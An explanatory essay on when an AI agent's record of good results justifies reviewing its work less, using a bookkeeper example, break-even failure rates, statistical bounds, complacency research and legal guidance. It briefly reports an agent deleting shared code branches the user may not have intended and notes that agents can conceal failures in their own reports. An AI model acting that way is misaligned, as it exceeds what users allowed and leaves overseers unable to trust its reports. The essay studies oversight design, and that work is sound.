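# When an AI agent's track record justifies reviewing its work less

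## What does it mean to review an agent less because of its record?

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It can run code, edit files, send messages or make payments. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent takes the actions itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent in much the same way, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

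Agents take actions, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, which the user may not have intended.

People tend to review an agent's work less as they gain experience with it, and official guidance allows for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that "if agents demonstrate reliability, approval requirements can be relaxed". Yet Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, warns in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* of automation bias, the tendency to "over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past". The two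 positions are compatible, because past results can be sound evidence about future ones and people can still rely on them more than they should. It is hard for users to tell whether they are relying on a good record too much.

### The forms of review

In an invented example, a bookkeeper uses an agent to match supplier invoices to payments. The agent looks for the payment that settles each invoice and marks the pair as matched. The bookkeeper has checked 200 matches and found no error. Each check costs $4 of her time. An error she misses costs $400, perhaps because the firm pays a supplier twice, which is as much as a hundred checks. She catches 80% of the errors in the matches she checks.

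She can review this agent in several ways. She can approve each match before it enters the books. She can approve a plan (match by invoice number, then by amount and date, set aside anything doubtful) and let the agent carry it out. She can inspect the finished work at the end of the day, either all of it or a random sample, say one match in ten. Or she can watch the agent while it runs and interrupt when something looks wrong. Many systems combine these methods. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review of agent systems, describes a common arrangement in which the agent runs unattended until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible action, and then stops to ask.

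The errors a reviewer can catch depend on which stage of the work she reviews. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. In the bookkeeper's case, the plan may be flawless and the agent may still misread a digit. Inspection afterward would reveal the error, but too late if the money has already gone out. A record gathered under one form of review therefore does not carry over to another, and two hundred approved plans do not show that the agent's matches were correct.

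Some oversight happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at a single company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides reviewing finished code and, rarely, watching the agent work, these developers wrote standing instructions and drafted plans with the agent. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. If an agent has done no harm while such a list was in force, its record shows how it behaves with the list, and is weaker evidence of how it will behave once someone removes the list.

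*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role. It illustrates each role with the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- As an **operator**, the user does the research and calls on the agent for help, for instance to summarize a report.
- As a **collaborator**, the user edits the agent's plan, takes on some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time.
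- As a **consultant**, the user comments on the plan and on interim findings, while the agent does the work.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or wants a sign-off on something consequential.
- As an **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The agent has the same model and tools in every version. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy, meaning how far an agent is designed to work without its user, is a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still have to ask before each step. So the bookkeeper moves from consultant to approver only if she, or whoever configures the software, decides that 200 good matches justify the change.

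### Fewer checks, or weaker ones

Reviewing an agent less can mean checking a smaller share of its outputs (a lower review rate) or checking each one less carefully. Suppose the bookkeeper checks one match in five as carefully as before. She now catches 80% of the errors in a fifth of the matches, which is 16% of all errors. Suppose instead that she still opens every match but only glances at it, and catches 20% of the errors. She catches about the same share in both cases, far below the 80% she caught by checking every match carefully.

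But the log shows that review has fallen only if she samples. It then contains 40 checks for every 200 matches, whereas if she glances it still contains 200, as it did when she was careful. Glancing also makes the record less reliable, because each glance adds another good result while hardly testing the agent. The log counts 200 glances as 200 checks, although they test the agent only about as well as 40 checks that missed nothing.

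Developers openly described this kind of thinning to Dhanorkar and colleagues. They glanced over the agent's summaries of its changes, read test results instead of the code, or took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Some of these shortcuts are sensible, and good tests may catch more than a tired reader would. But each shortcut has its own detection rate, which nobody in the interviews had measured. Approval records don't provide that rate. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so a logged approval is weak evidence that somebody read the request. This is presumably why IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, wants organizations to audit their human oversight regularly as well as their agents.

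### Evidence, fatigue and lack of time

The bookkeeper might check less in the third month than in the first because she has learned from the results that the agent rarely makes mistakes. She might also check less because she is worn out from checking, has fallen into the habit of clicking "approve", or has no time left at the end of the quarter.

Of the reasons a user might review an agent less, only what she has learned about the agent bears on how often it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. They trace part of the trouble to the user's double role, since the person who wants the task finished is also the person who is supposed to stop it. This fatigue grows with the number of prompts, whatever they contain, so it would set in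 equally with a bad agent whose errors the user had failed to notice.

Reviewing less because time is short is different from reviewing less because of the agent's record. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Time pressure can make checks harder to fit in, but it doesn't change how often the agent fails. A bookkeeper who skips her checks at the end of the quarter has accepted a risk, perhaps reasonably, but she did so because she was short of time, not because of her 200 good matches.

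Low stakes are a good reason to check an agent's work less, but that reason doesn't depend on the agent's record and applies from the first day. A developer in the same interviews was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. This becomes a problem when people carry the habit over to work that others depend on.

In all of these cases, an observer sees only that a person checks less, and the amount of checking doesn't reveal what the person believes. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users how much they trusted the answers and whether they double-checked them before acting. The correlation was .01, with a margin of error that excludes a strong link but not a weak one. One participant reported usually trusting the answer and always checking it anyway. The evidence is limited because most respondents were students,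 each attitude was measured with a single question, and the study covered chatbots rather than agents. Still, it is enough to show that we can't conclude someone has found an agent reliable just because she checks its work less.

A better test is for the user to ask herself which results justify the lighter review and what result would make her return to full checking. If she is relying on evidence, she can answer both questions, and she will still check closely where she has no results. Someone who has merely grown tired will tend to check less everywhere.

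### Failure rates and beliefs about them

The failure rate, *p*, is the share of an agent's outputs on a stated kind of task that contain an error that matters. If the agent gets one invoice match in a hundred wrong, *p* is 1%. The bookkeeper can't observe *p* directly, so she has to estimate it from 200 results.

Suppose that her checks miss nothing and that she considers only two possibilities, a careful agent with a failure rate of 0.1% and a careless one with a rate of 2%. A careful agent would get through 200 matches without an error about 82% of the time (0.999 to the power of 200), and a careless one less than 2% of the time. Her prior is what she believed before she saw any results, and her posterior is what she ought to believe afterward. If she began with equal odds, she should now be about 98% sure that the agent is careful. If she began by giving the careful agent one chance in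 ten, she should be about 84% sure. Two people can therefore rightly hold different beliefs after seeing the same record, and a third who knew that the agent had done badly elsewhere might reasonably take longer to be convinced.

A confidence bound does not require a prior. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at 95% confidence. An agent with a failure rate of 1.5% would produce 200 matches in a row just under 5% of the time, so the bound here is roughly 1.5%. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a record even less often. The bound is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1.5%, but that claim would need a prior. Nor is the bound an estimate of the agent's failure rate, which may be far lower.

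Her checks miss some errors, however. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a reviewer who checks a faulty output notices the fault, and hers is 80%. A check turns up an error only if the agent has made one and she notices it, which happens at the rate *p* × *d*. With a failure rate of 1%, the agent would make an average of two errors in 200 matches, and she would find 1.6 of them. Her 200 results are therefore clean only in the sense that she found no errors, though the agent may have made some, so the true upper bound on its failure rate is somewhat higher than 1.5%.

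### What a justification has to establish

To check less because of the record, the bookkeeper has to establish that failures are rare enough for the stakes, that any failures would have shown up in the record, and that the next task resembles the past ones. Safety engineers have long set similar conditions for reusing a component that nobody has formally assessed, which they can sometimes justify by arguing from its history that it is "proven in use". *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives the conditions from the mathematics of rare random events. People must operate the component in a representative environment, be able to observe every failure, and record every failure and all the time in use. The component must also stay the same, and a version with a bug fixed usually counts as a new one.

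Their examples show how a good record can be too short to establish safety. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that the machines had run for 50,000 hours without a failure by the day before the first incident. The standard they use requires 300,000 hours for even its weakest grade of safety claim, so the record had not shown that failures were rare enough for a machine that can kill.

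A record can omit failures even when the reviewer looks carefully. If one of the 200 matches was wrong, there was a one-in-five chance that the bookkeeper passed over it, and some errors are discovered only months later, when a supplier complains. Agents can also conceal their own failures in their reports, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so a history compiled from an agent's summaries is weaker evidence than one compiled from the bank statements.

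Ariane 5 failed because its flight conditions did not resemble those behind its software's record. Its engineers took over a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket and, trusting its history, reduced the testing. The new rocket accelerated harder sideways. On its first flight, in June 1996, a number became too large for the space the software allowed for it, and the computers crashed. Even a perfect record over more than a hundred Ariane 4 missions would not have helped, because none of those missions had put that demand on the software. The Therac-25 had a subtler version of the problem, because the change was in how people used the machine. One of its faults, present from the start, appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast.

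An agent's user may not know that something has changed. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had set up the agent and probably chosen its model. That alone would be a serious gap under the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), guidance from an industry body for safety engineering. The policy requires anyone who relies on a device's history to have its revision records, a formal system for collecting failure data and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable. Few bookkeepers need all of this to protect $400. But if our bookkeeper has recorded only the number of matches, 200, she cannot tell whether they included foreign currencies or part payments, or whether the agent that made them is the one she is using today.

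## When does lighter review save more than it risks?

Checking an output takes time whether or not the output is wrong, but it saves money only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. A user can therefore benefit from checking less if the agent makes mistakes rarely enough. How rare the mistakes must be depends on how long a check takes, how much money an error would lose, and how often the reviewer catches errors.

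### The break-even failure rate

Suppose the bookkeeper lets a match through unchecked. It is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong match costs an amount *L*, so her average loss is *p* × *L*. If she checks the match, she pays the cost of the check, *c*, every time. She also still loses *L* whenever the match is wrong and she overlooks the error, which averages *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Subtracting the cost of checking from the cost of not checking gives what she gains:

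gain from one check = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

The break-even failure rate, at which the gain is zero, is *p* = *c* / (*d* × *L*). For the invoices, this is 4 / (0.8 × 400) = 1.25%, or one wrong match in 80.

If the agent's failure rate is 1%, a batch of 1,000 matches contains ten errors on average, and letting them all through costs $4,000. Checking the whole batch costs $4,000 in time, plus $800 for the two errors she overlooks, so she is better off not checking. If the failure rate is 2%, not checking costs $8,000 and checking costs $5,600.

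The break-even rate moves a good deal with the circumstances.

| The bookkeeper's situation | Cost of a check | Detection rate | Loss avoided | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $4 | 80% | $400 | 1.25% |
| An error costs ten times as much | $4 | 80% | $4,000 | 0.125% |
| Suppliers return half the money unasked | $4 | 80% | $200 | 2.5% |
| Better software halves the time per check | $2 | 80% | $400 | 0.625% |
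| She only glances at each match | $0.50 | 20% | $400 | 0.625% |

*L* is the harm that catching the error prevents, so it depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake and when the check happens. A check before a payment goes out can save the full $400, but a check afterward can save only what the firm recovers. If the firm recovers a quarter of the money, *L* falls to $100 and the break-even rate rises to 5%. When an action is hard to reverse, approval in advance is worth more and inspection afterward is worth less.

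The last row of the table shows that glancing can make sense. At a 1% failure rate, a 50-cent glance prevents an average loss of 80 cents, while a careful $4 check prevents only $3.20. Careful checking is better when the failure rate is above about 1.5%. She would learn little about the agent from glancing, though.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the size of the invoice. If an error costs the full amount of the invoice and the agent gets 0.5% of matches wrong, a check saves more than it costs only on invoices above $1,000. A bookkeeper who wants to check less should usually start by skipping checks on small invoices.

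A reviewer who checks one piece of work gives up whatever else she could have done with the time. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on running programming agents in large organizations, Jarmak (2026) notes that reviewers there were already short of time before agents began producing code. A reviewer with too little time has to skip even some worthwhile checks, so she does best to start with the checks that prevent the most loss per minute.

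The bookkeeper doesn't know *p*, but because the average loss is proportional to *p*, she should use the average of the failure rates she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose, as before, that the agent is either careful and fails 0.1% of the time or careless and fails 2% of the time. After 200 clean matches, and allowing for the errors she misses, she should expect a failure rate of about 0.2% if she began with equal odds, or about 0.7% if she began by giving the agent only a one in ten chance of being careful. Both are below the break-even rate of 1.25%, although the 95% upper bound is 1.5% or a little more. A user who insists that the upper bound fall below the break-even rate is therefore asking for more evidence than average costs require, though she may have good reason to if she distrusts her starting assumptions.

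### What a check is worth for later outputs

The bookkeeper also learns about the agent from every check, so a check that loses money by itself can still be worth doing. The calculation so far leaves out this benefit to later matches.

The more skeptical bookkeeper initially thought there was a one in ten chance that the agent was careful. After 200 clean matches, she still thinks there is a 30% chance that it is careless. Each further check gains her $2.40 if the agent is careless and loses her $3.68 if it is careful, for an average loss of about $1.90. If only one match remained, she should therefore let it through unchecked.

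Now suppose that 1,000 matches remain. She checks the next 100, then checks all the rest if she finds any error and stops if she doesn't. The first 100 checks lose her about $190 on average. They give her an 80% chance of exposing the agent if it is careless and an 8% chance of wrongly suspecting it if it is careful. She saves an average of about $330 on the other 900 matches, which leaves her about $140 better off than if she had stopped checking at once.

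If only 200 matches remain, the same plan leaves her about $150 worse off, because she can apply what she learns to only 100 of them. Checking to gain information therefore makes most sense early in a long working relationship with an agent. A user who expects to rely on an agent for years has a reason to keep checking some outputs even after she could stop under the break-even rule alone.

### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

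A bookkeeper who follows the rule with an agent that fails 1% of the time will miss all ten errors in 1,000 matches. An auditor who looked only at those errors might call her complacent, but checking every match would have cost the firm $800 more.

Researchers who study how people monitor machines had this dispute long before AI agents. Experimenters had been inferring complacency from the failures that people missed. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged that inference in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), and Moray developed the argument in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutectic Behaviour* (2003). Someone who watches several displays can look at only one at a time, so even a conscientious observer will miss a fault that appears and disappears between two looks. Looking at one display more often means looking at the others less, so even the best division of attention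 lets some failures through.

On this view, complacency means looking less often than the best strategy requires, regardless of what the person misses. Moray called looking too often skepticism and looking about the right amount "eutectic" behavior. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher must work out how often that person should have looked. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency" on moral grounds. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they warn that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

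Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modeled a flight simulation used in earlier complacency experiments. Participants steer an aircraft with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks within limits and watch four engine gauges. An automated system corrects most of the abnormal gauge readings. When it fails to correct one, the participant has ten seconds to step in. After that, the gauge resets and the computer records a miss without telling the participant.

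In the model, each of the three tasks has a penalty that ranges from 1, if the participant never looks at it, to 0, if the participant looks at nothing else. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of automation failures that the participant misses. To measure how quickly each penalty falls, the researchers had people look at one part of the screen at fixed intervals, timed by a metronome, and recorded how well they did. Assuming one look per second, they calculated that the total penalty would be smallest if participants looked at the steering display every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

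This optimum was almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or only 56.25%, because the model penalizes the share of failures missed rather than the number. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, so the reliable automation failed twice and the unreliable one seven times. The penalty for missing every failure is the same in both cases, so missing one of the two is as bad as missing half of the seven. The break-even rule, under which a more reliable system deserves fewer checks, still applies to the bookkeeper. She loses $400 per error however many errors there are, so a look is worth less to her when errors are rare. Bagheri and Jamieson's result holds for someone who must catch a fixed share of failures, but it doesn't show that a user who loses money on each failure should ignore the agent's reliability.

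They then applied the model to eye-tracking data from one of their earlier experiments, in which 24 people each completed two hours of the simulation. The automation was constantly reliable for some, constantly unreliable for others, and alternated between the two for the rest. People with the reliable automation looked at the gauges less than the others did, and less than was optimal, which looks like complacency by Moray's test.

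Bagheri and Jamieson argue against complacency as the explanation, because complacency should grow with long exposure to a reliable system. The group with reliable automation did worse over the first three ten-minute blocks but then improved, and by the eighth block its members were watching the gauges about as efficiently as everyone else. The number of failures they caught did not recover in the same way, so counting only misses would have hidden the improvement. Misses were also a crude measure for this group, because each block had only two failures and a single miss halved a person's score.

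The evidence for that recovery is weak. Each condition had few participants, and the overall improvement across blocks did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.09, where *p* is a probability value, not a failure rate). The optimum is also idealized, because it assumes that people look at regular intervals and never glance down at the keyboard. Participants in most conditions fell short of it, including those with unreliable automation. The experiment supports Moray's point about method, but it is weaker evidence on whether these participants were complacent.

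Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answered the criticism in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) by defining complacency against a standard. A person is complacent only if they monitor an automated system less often than some standard or optimum demands, and this has an observable effect on performance, such as a missed or late response. A miss alone therefore no longer counts, which was Moray's main demand. The definition is still looser than Moray's, because the standard could be an employer's written procedure rather than a mathematical optimum.

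Requiring an observable effect gives researchers something to measure, but it is less useful to someone deciding how much to check. If two bookkeepers neglected the same invoices, only the one whose agent happened to fail would meet the definition. Before any failure, each can only compare her checking with a standard.

The break-even rule provides such a standard, as long as it uses the failure rate she could reasonably have expected from her evidence at the time. If she had good grounds to expect 0.5% and the true rate turns out to be 3%, she was unlucky or misinformed, but not complacent. She was complacent if she stopped checking without grounds for any figure, even if the agent turned out to be excellent.

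Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarizes, would drop the word and ask whether people missed a risk or saw it and accepted it. In the rule's terms, someone may have misjudged *p* or *L*, or may have judged both correctly and decided that the check wasn't worth doing. Better information helps someone who misjudged the risk, while someone who judged it correctly may need a different incentive or no correction at all.

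A near miss on a British railway in May 2015 shows that people can misjudge a risk after very little experience. A team of track workers near Doncaster had walked back from their work site with trains still running, and nothing had happened. After lunch they assumed they could safely do it again. One uneventful walk was almost no evidence that another would be safe, and they could have been killed.

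### Rare losses that a firm cannot absorb

The break-even rule compares averages, which are a good guide when losses are small and numerous. If a firm pays out $400 now and then, its gains and losses will even out over a few thousand invoices, but they won't if a single error can close the firm.

Suppose that once in 100,000 payments the agent empties the firm's account of $200,000. A check that catches 80% of such errors prevents an average loss of $1.60 per payment and costs $4, so under the rule the firm should skip it. But without the check, a firm that makes 12,000 payments a year would have an 11% chance of losing the $200,000 in that year. Many owners would pay well above the average loss to avoid that, for the same reason they buy fire insurance.

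A track record is little help in such a case. The break-even rate for a $200,000 loss is one in 40,000, and 200 clean matches are almost no evidence about events that rare. It is usually cheaper to limit the damage. If the bank refuses any transfer above $5,000 without a second signature, the agent can no longer empty the account in one payment, and somebody has to check only the few payments above the limit. A daily cap would limit the loss from many small transfers. Jarmak similarly lets programming agents gain authority within a given class of actions but permanently requires some approvals.

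### Losses that fall on other people

Everything so far has assumed that the person who saves the cost of the check also bears the loss. Suppose a wrong match leaves a supplier unpaid for two months, costing the bookkeeper's firm $20 in correspondence and the supplier $380 in interest and lost business. If she counts only her firm's loss, the break-even error rate is 25%. If she counts the whole loss, it is 1.25%, as before.

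Counting other people's losses in full makes the comparison of savings and losses accurate, but lighter review may still be unfair to them. The firm saves time while the supplier carries the risk, usually without knowing it. The supplier also can't see the agent's record to judge whether the firm has read it correctly. A user may choose to risk her own money, but to risk someone else's she needs that person's agreement, a way to compensate them or a rule that both sides accept.

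The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says that a lawyer's good experience with an AI tool can reduce her duty to check its work. Using a tool designed for legal practice, or using a tool for a discrete task "such as generating ideas", "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool "provides a reasonable basis for relying on its results". In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer has a tool summarize a large set of contracts. If she tests it on a smaller subset and finds the summaries accurate, she may not have to review the whole set by hand.

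Mississippi's bar adopted the passage on prior experience word for word in its Opinion 267. National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes both opinions. It gives the example of a lawyer who starts checking a research tool's citations less because she has used it for some time and never seen it invent a case. The article argues that her experience is a weak basis for checking less, because vendors keep changing the models and settings behind the tool, and the ABA opinion itself calls the technology "a rapidly moving target". The contract example has the same weakness, since it doesn't require the subset to resemble the rest of the contracts or the tool to stay the same between the test and the job.

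When a tool changes often, old experience with it becomes less informative but not worthless, so the article goes too far in concluding that prior experience can never justify less verification. For citations, however, the break-even rule supports nearly the same conclusion. Suppose that a lawyer can look up a case for $10 of her time, that she always notices when it doesn't exist, and that filing an invented one costs $5,000 in sanctions and lost business. The break-even rate is then 0.2%, or one invented case in 500. The ABA opinion cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated, or produced false material, between 17% and 33% of the time. Tools have improved since then, but a lawyer would need to verify a great many citations to show that her tool's rate was below one in 500. If she has never seen it invent a case, that is evidence of a low rate only if she was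 looking the cases up.

Generating ideas is different, because the lawyer will think each idea through before she uses it and a bad one does little harm. Such low stakes justify light review even without a track record. The ABA's sentence mentions them together with a good record, so a reader can easily take a good record as enough reason for light review when only low stakes would be enough.

Other guidance gives less weight to an agent's track record. Texas's Opinion 705, from early 2025, warns against "unthinking reliance" and requires rigorous verification of case law, according to NetForLawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)*. In California, a State Bar committee has proposed adding a duty to verify to the rules of professional conduct, as the title of California Courts Newsroom's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify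 Every AI Output* (2026) indicates. The Florida Bar's proposed opinion on agents would rule out some work for them, however long their track record. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that under the proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

A flat duty to verify every output requires some checks that cost more than they save under the break-even rule, but it has advantages where clients and courts bear the loss. Without that duty, the lawyer who wants to save time would also estimate the failure rate, and nobody else could easily test her estimate. A court can tell whether a cited case exists far more easily than it can judge whether a lawyer had seen enough good results to stop checking. Where the duty applies, the bookkeeper's calculation can justify more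 checking than the duty requires but never less. The duty sets how often the lawyer must check, but not how carefully.

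## How many good results are enough?

Judging by average costs, the bookkeeper should stop checking once she expects the agent to fail less than 1.25% of the time. She has 200 clean results, but her own checks miss one error in five, so some of those results could contain hidden errors. If the suppliers' year-end statements have since confirmed all 200 matches, and the coming invoices resemble those she has seen, how low a failure rate can she infer?

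### The zero-failure bound

An agent with failure rate *p* gets one match right with probability 1 − *p*. It gets *N* matches right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, provided that one result has no bearing on the next. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

For 200 matches the bound is 1.49%.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*N*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster cannot rule out a disaster rate of 3%. They recommend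 the shortcut for more than 30 cases. For 200 matches it gives 1.5%. For ten it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 25.9%.

Halving the bound takes twice as many results. The bookkeeper needs 239 clean matches to bring it below 1.25%. With one error in 200 results, the bound is 2.35%, and she would need 378 results in all, with no further error, to get it below 1.25%.

### What the prior does

The bound leaves out whatever the bookkeeper knew about the agent beforehand. To include it, statisticians often describe her initial beliefs with a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible failure rates whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its height at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). The probability of seeing *k* errors in *N* results is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, so the exponents add, and the result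 is another Beta distribution with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *N* − *k* in place of *b*. The failure rate she should now expect is its mean:

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *N*)

The prior therefore works like imaginary results, *a* failures and *b* successes, that she adds to the real ones. With *a* = *b* = 1, the prior is uniform, so every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After 200 clean matches, she should expect a failure rate of 1/202, or about 0.5%.

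| Prior | Expected failure rate at the start | After 10 clean results | After 200 clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 0.50% |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 | 50% | 4.5% | 0.25% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 19 | 5% | 3.3% | 0.45% |
| *a* = 5, *b* = 95 | 5% | 4.5% | 1.67% |

Two of the priors start at 50%, and statisticians have proposed both for people who know nothing, but their estimates differ by a factor of two after 200 results. The two people who start at 5% disagree even more, because one holds that opinion as if it rested on 20 results and the other as if it rested on 100. After 200 clean matches, the second person still expects a failure rate above the break-even rate and should go on checking. Her position is reasonable if she has seen comparable agents fail 5% of the time.

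*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such conflicts that analysts should put what they know into the prior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, the modest-looking uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the agent gets more than half of all matches wrong, which few people who had tried the agent for an afternoon would believe.

### Why the bound and the average disagree

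After 200 clean matches, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate (1.49%) is above the break-even rate of 1.25%, but the expected failure rate (0.5%) is well below it. Both calculations are right. Under the uniform prior, there is still an 8% chance that the true failure rate exceeds 1.25%, which is too high for someone who insists on 95% confidence. Someone who goes by the average can accept that chance, because the failure rates in the other 92% of cases are low enough to outweigh it.

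For small, frequent losses like these, the average is the better guide. She should expect to lose about $2 on an unchecked match. A check costs $4 and would prevent 80% of that loss, or $1.58. On this reasoning, she could have stopped checking after 79 clean results.

The bound is more useful when she has to convince somebody else, such as an auditor, because it doesn't depend on her prior, which the auditor may not share. It also makes sense if a wrong decision would go unnoticed for years or if a single failure could ruin the firm. At 239 clean results, both standards are met. The extra 39 checks take $156 of her time and prevent about $57 of losses on average, so their net cost is only about $100.

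Using the bound in a calculation that calls for an average gives misleading results. If the bookkeeper used 1.49% as her estimate, she would think each check gained her 76 cents, when on average it loses $2.42. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of a similar problem with comparisons. Suppose her old agent made 10 errors in 2,000 matches, a rate of 0.5%, and she applies the rule of three to the new agent's 200 clean matches. The new agent then looks three times as bad as the old one, despite having no recorded errors. Under a uniform prior, she would expect an error rate of 0.55% from the old agent and 0.5% from the new. Adding bounds together makes the result even more pessimistic. If a job passes through three agents with 200 clean results each, the three bounds add up to about 4.5%, but the chance that all three agents are that bad at once is far less than one in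 twenty.

### Thresholds for approving an agent's actions

Some tools that supervise agents stop asking for approval after a fixed number of clean results, often ten. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the zero-failure bound to this practice. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which sells the product they evaluate, a gate that holds an agent's commands until a person approves them. Their commercial interest matters more for their choice of which failure rate to tolerate for each kind of action than for the thresholds, which anyone can recompute.

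Ten clean approvals are not enough to exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. Taneja and Weber add that this is not a forecast, since a user with a uniform prior should put the chance of the eleventh action failing at only 8.3%. They argue that ten results are hardly enough to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

| Failure rate the user tolerates | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average number of approvals to get there, if the agent fails at exactly that rate |
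|---|---|---|
| 10% (for example, writing documentation) | 29 | 202 |
| 5% (ordinary system commands) | 59 | 392 |
| 2% (changes to a program's main logic) | 149 | 965 |

The last column is so much larger because the gate's counter resets to zero whenever the user rejects an action. In a trial in which an agent installed add-ons from a public registry, the gate asked for approval of 2.7 ordinary commands per add-on, so 392 approvals would take about 140 installations. Thirteen of the 33 kinds of action, including deleting a repository and reading stored passwords, always require approval. The gate as shipped applies a single threshold to the other 20, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that the default is still ten.

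The averages in the table are for a borderline agent. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time would complete a run of 59 after about 69 approvals on average, so restarting the count after a failure barely delays a good agent. The rule's greater weakness is that it eventually lets bad agents through, because the 95% confidence applies to a single attempt and the rule allows any number of attempts. If the user keeps going, an agent that fails 10% of the time, twice the tolerated rate, will also produce 59 clean results in a row, after about 5,000 approvals on average.

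Restarting the count also discards evidence. By the time an agent with a 5% failure rate earns its exemption, the user has typically rejected about 20 of its actions. The whole record would give an estimated failure rate of about 5%, while the final run alone gives an upper bound just below 5%. Beta-binomial updating would include the earlier failures. Taneja and Weber considered it but preferred a simple count because an auditor can replay it from the log.

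An old failure can still raise the number of good results needed, even after somebody has fixed its cause. Littlewood and Wright examined this for safety-critical software in 1997, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reproduces their figures. To be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks, an assessor with a uniform prior needs to see it handle 4,602 without a failure. If it fails once along the way, a cautious assessor assumes that the repair changed nothing, and the total rises to 9,229.

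### When results are not independent

The zero-failure bound is calculated as if each match were an independent test of the agent. In practice, results tend to be correlated. Suppose the 200 invoices came from ten suppliers, 20 from each, and the agent either reads a supplier's layout correctly every time or misreads it every time. The bookkeeper then has only ten independent results, so her bound on the share of suppliers whose invoices the agent gets wrong is 25.9%, the same as after ten approvals.

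Most records fall between these extremes. Suppose each invoice has 19 others from the same supplier, and the correlation between any two of that supplier's matches is 0.1. The usual correction divides the 200 results by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, which leaves the equivalent of 69 independent results and a bound of about 4.2%. Taneja and Weber describe their thresholds as minimums because an agent's repeated actions on one resource are correlated. Salako and Muhammad report from earlier work that even small departures from independence can considerably change a conservative assessment.

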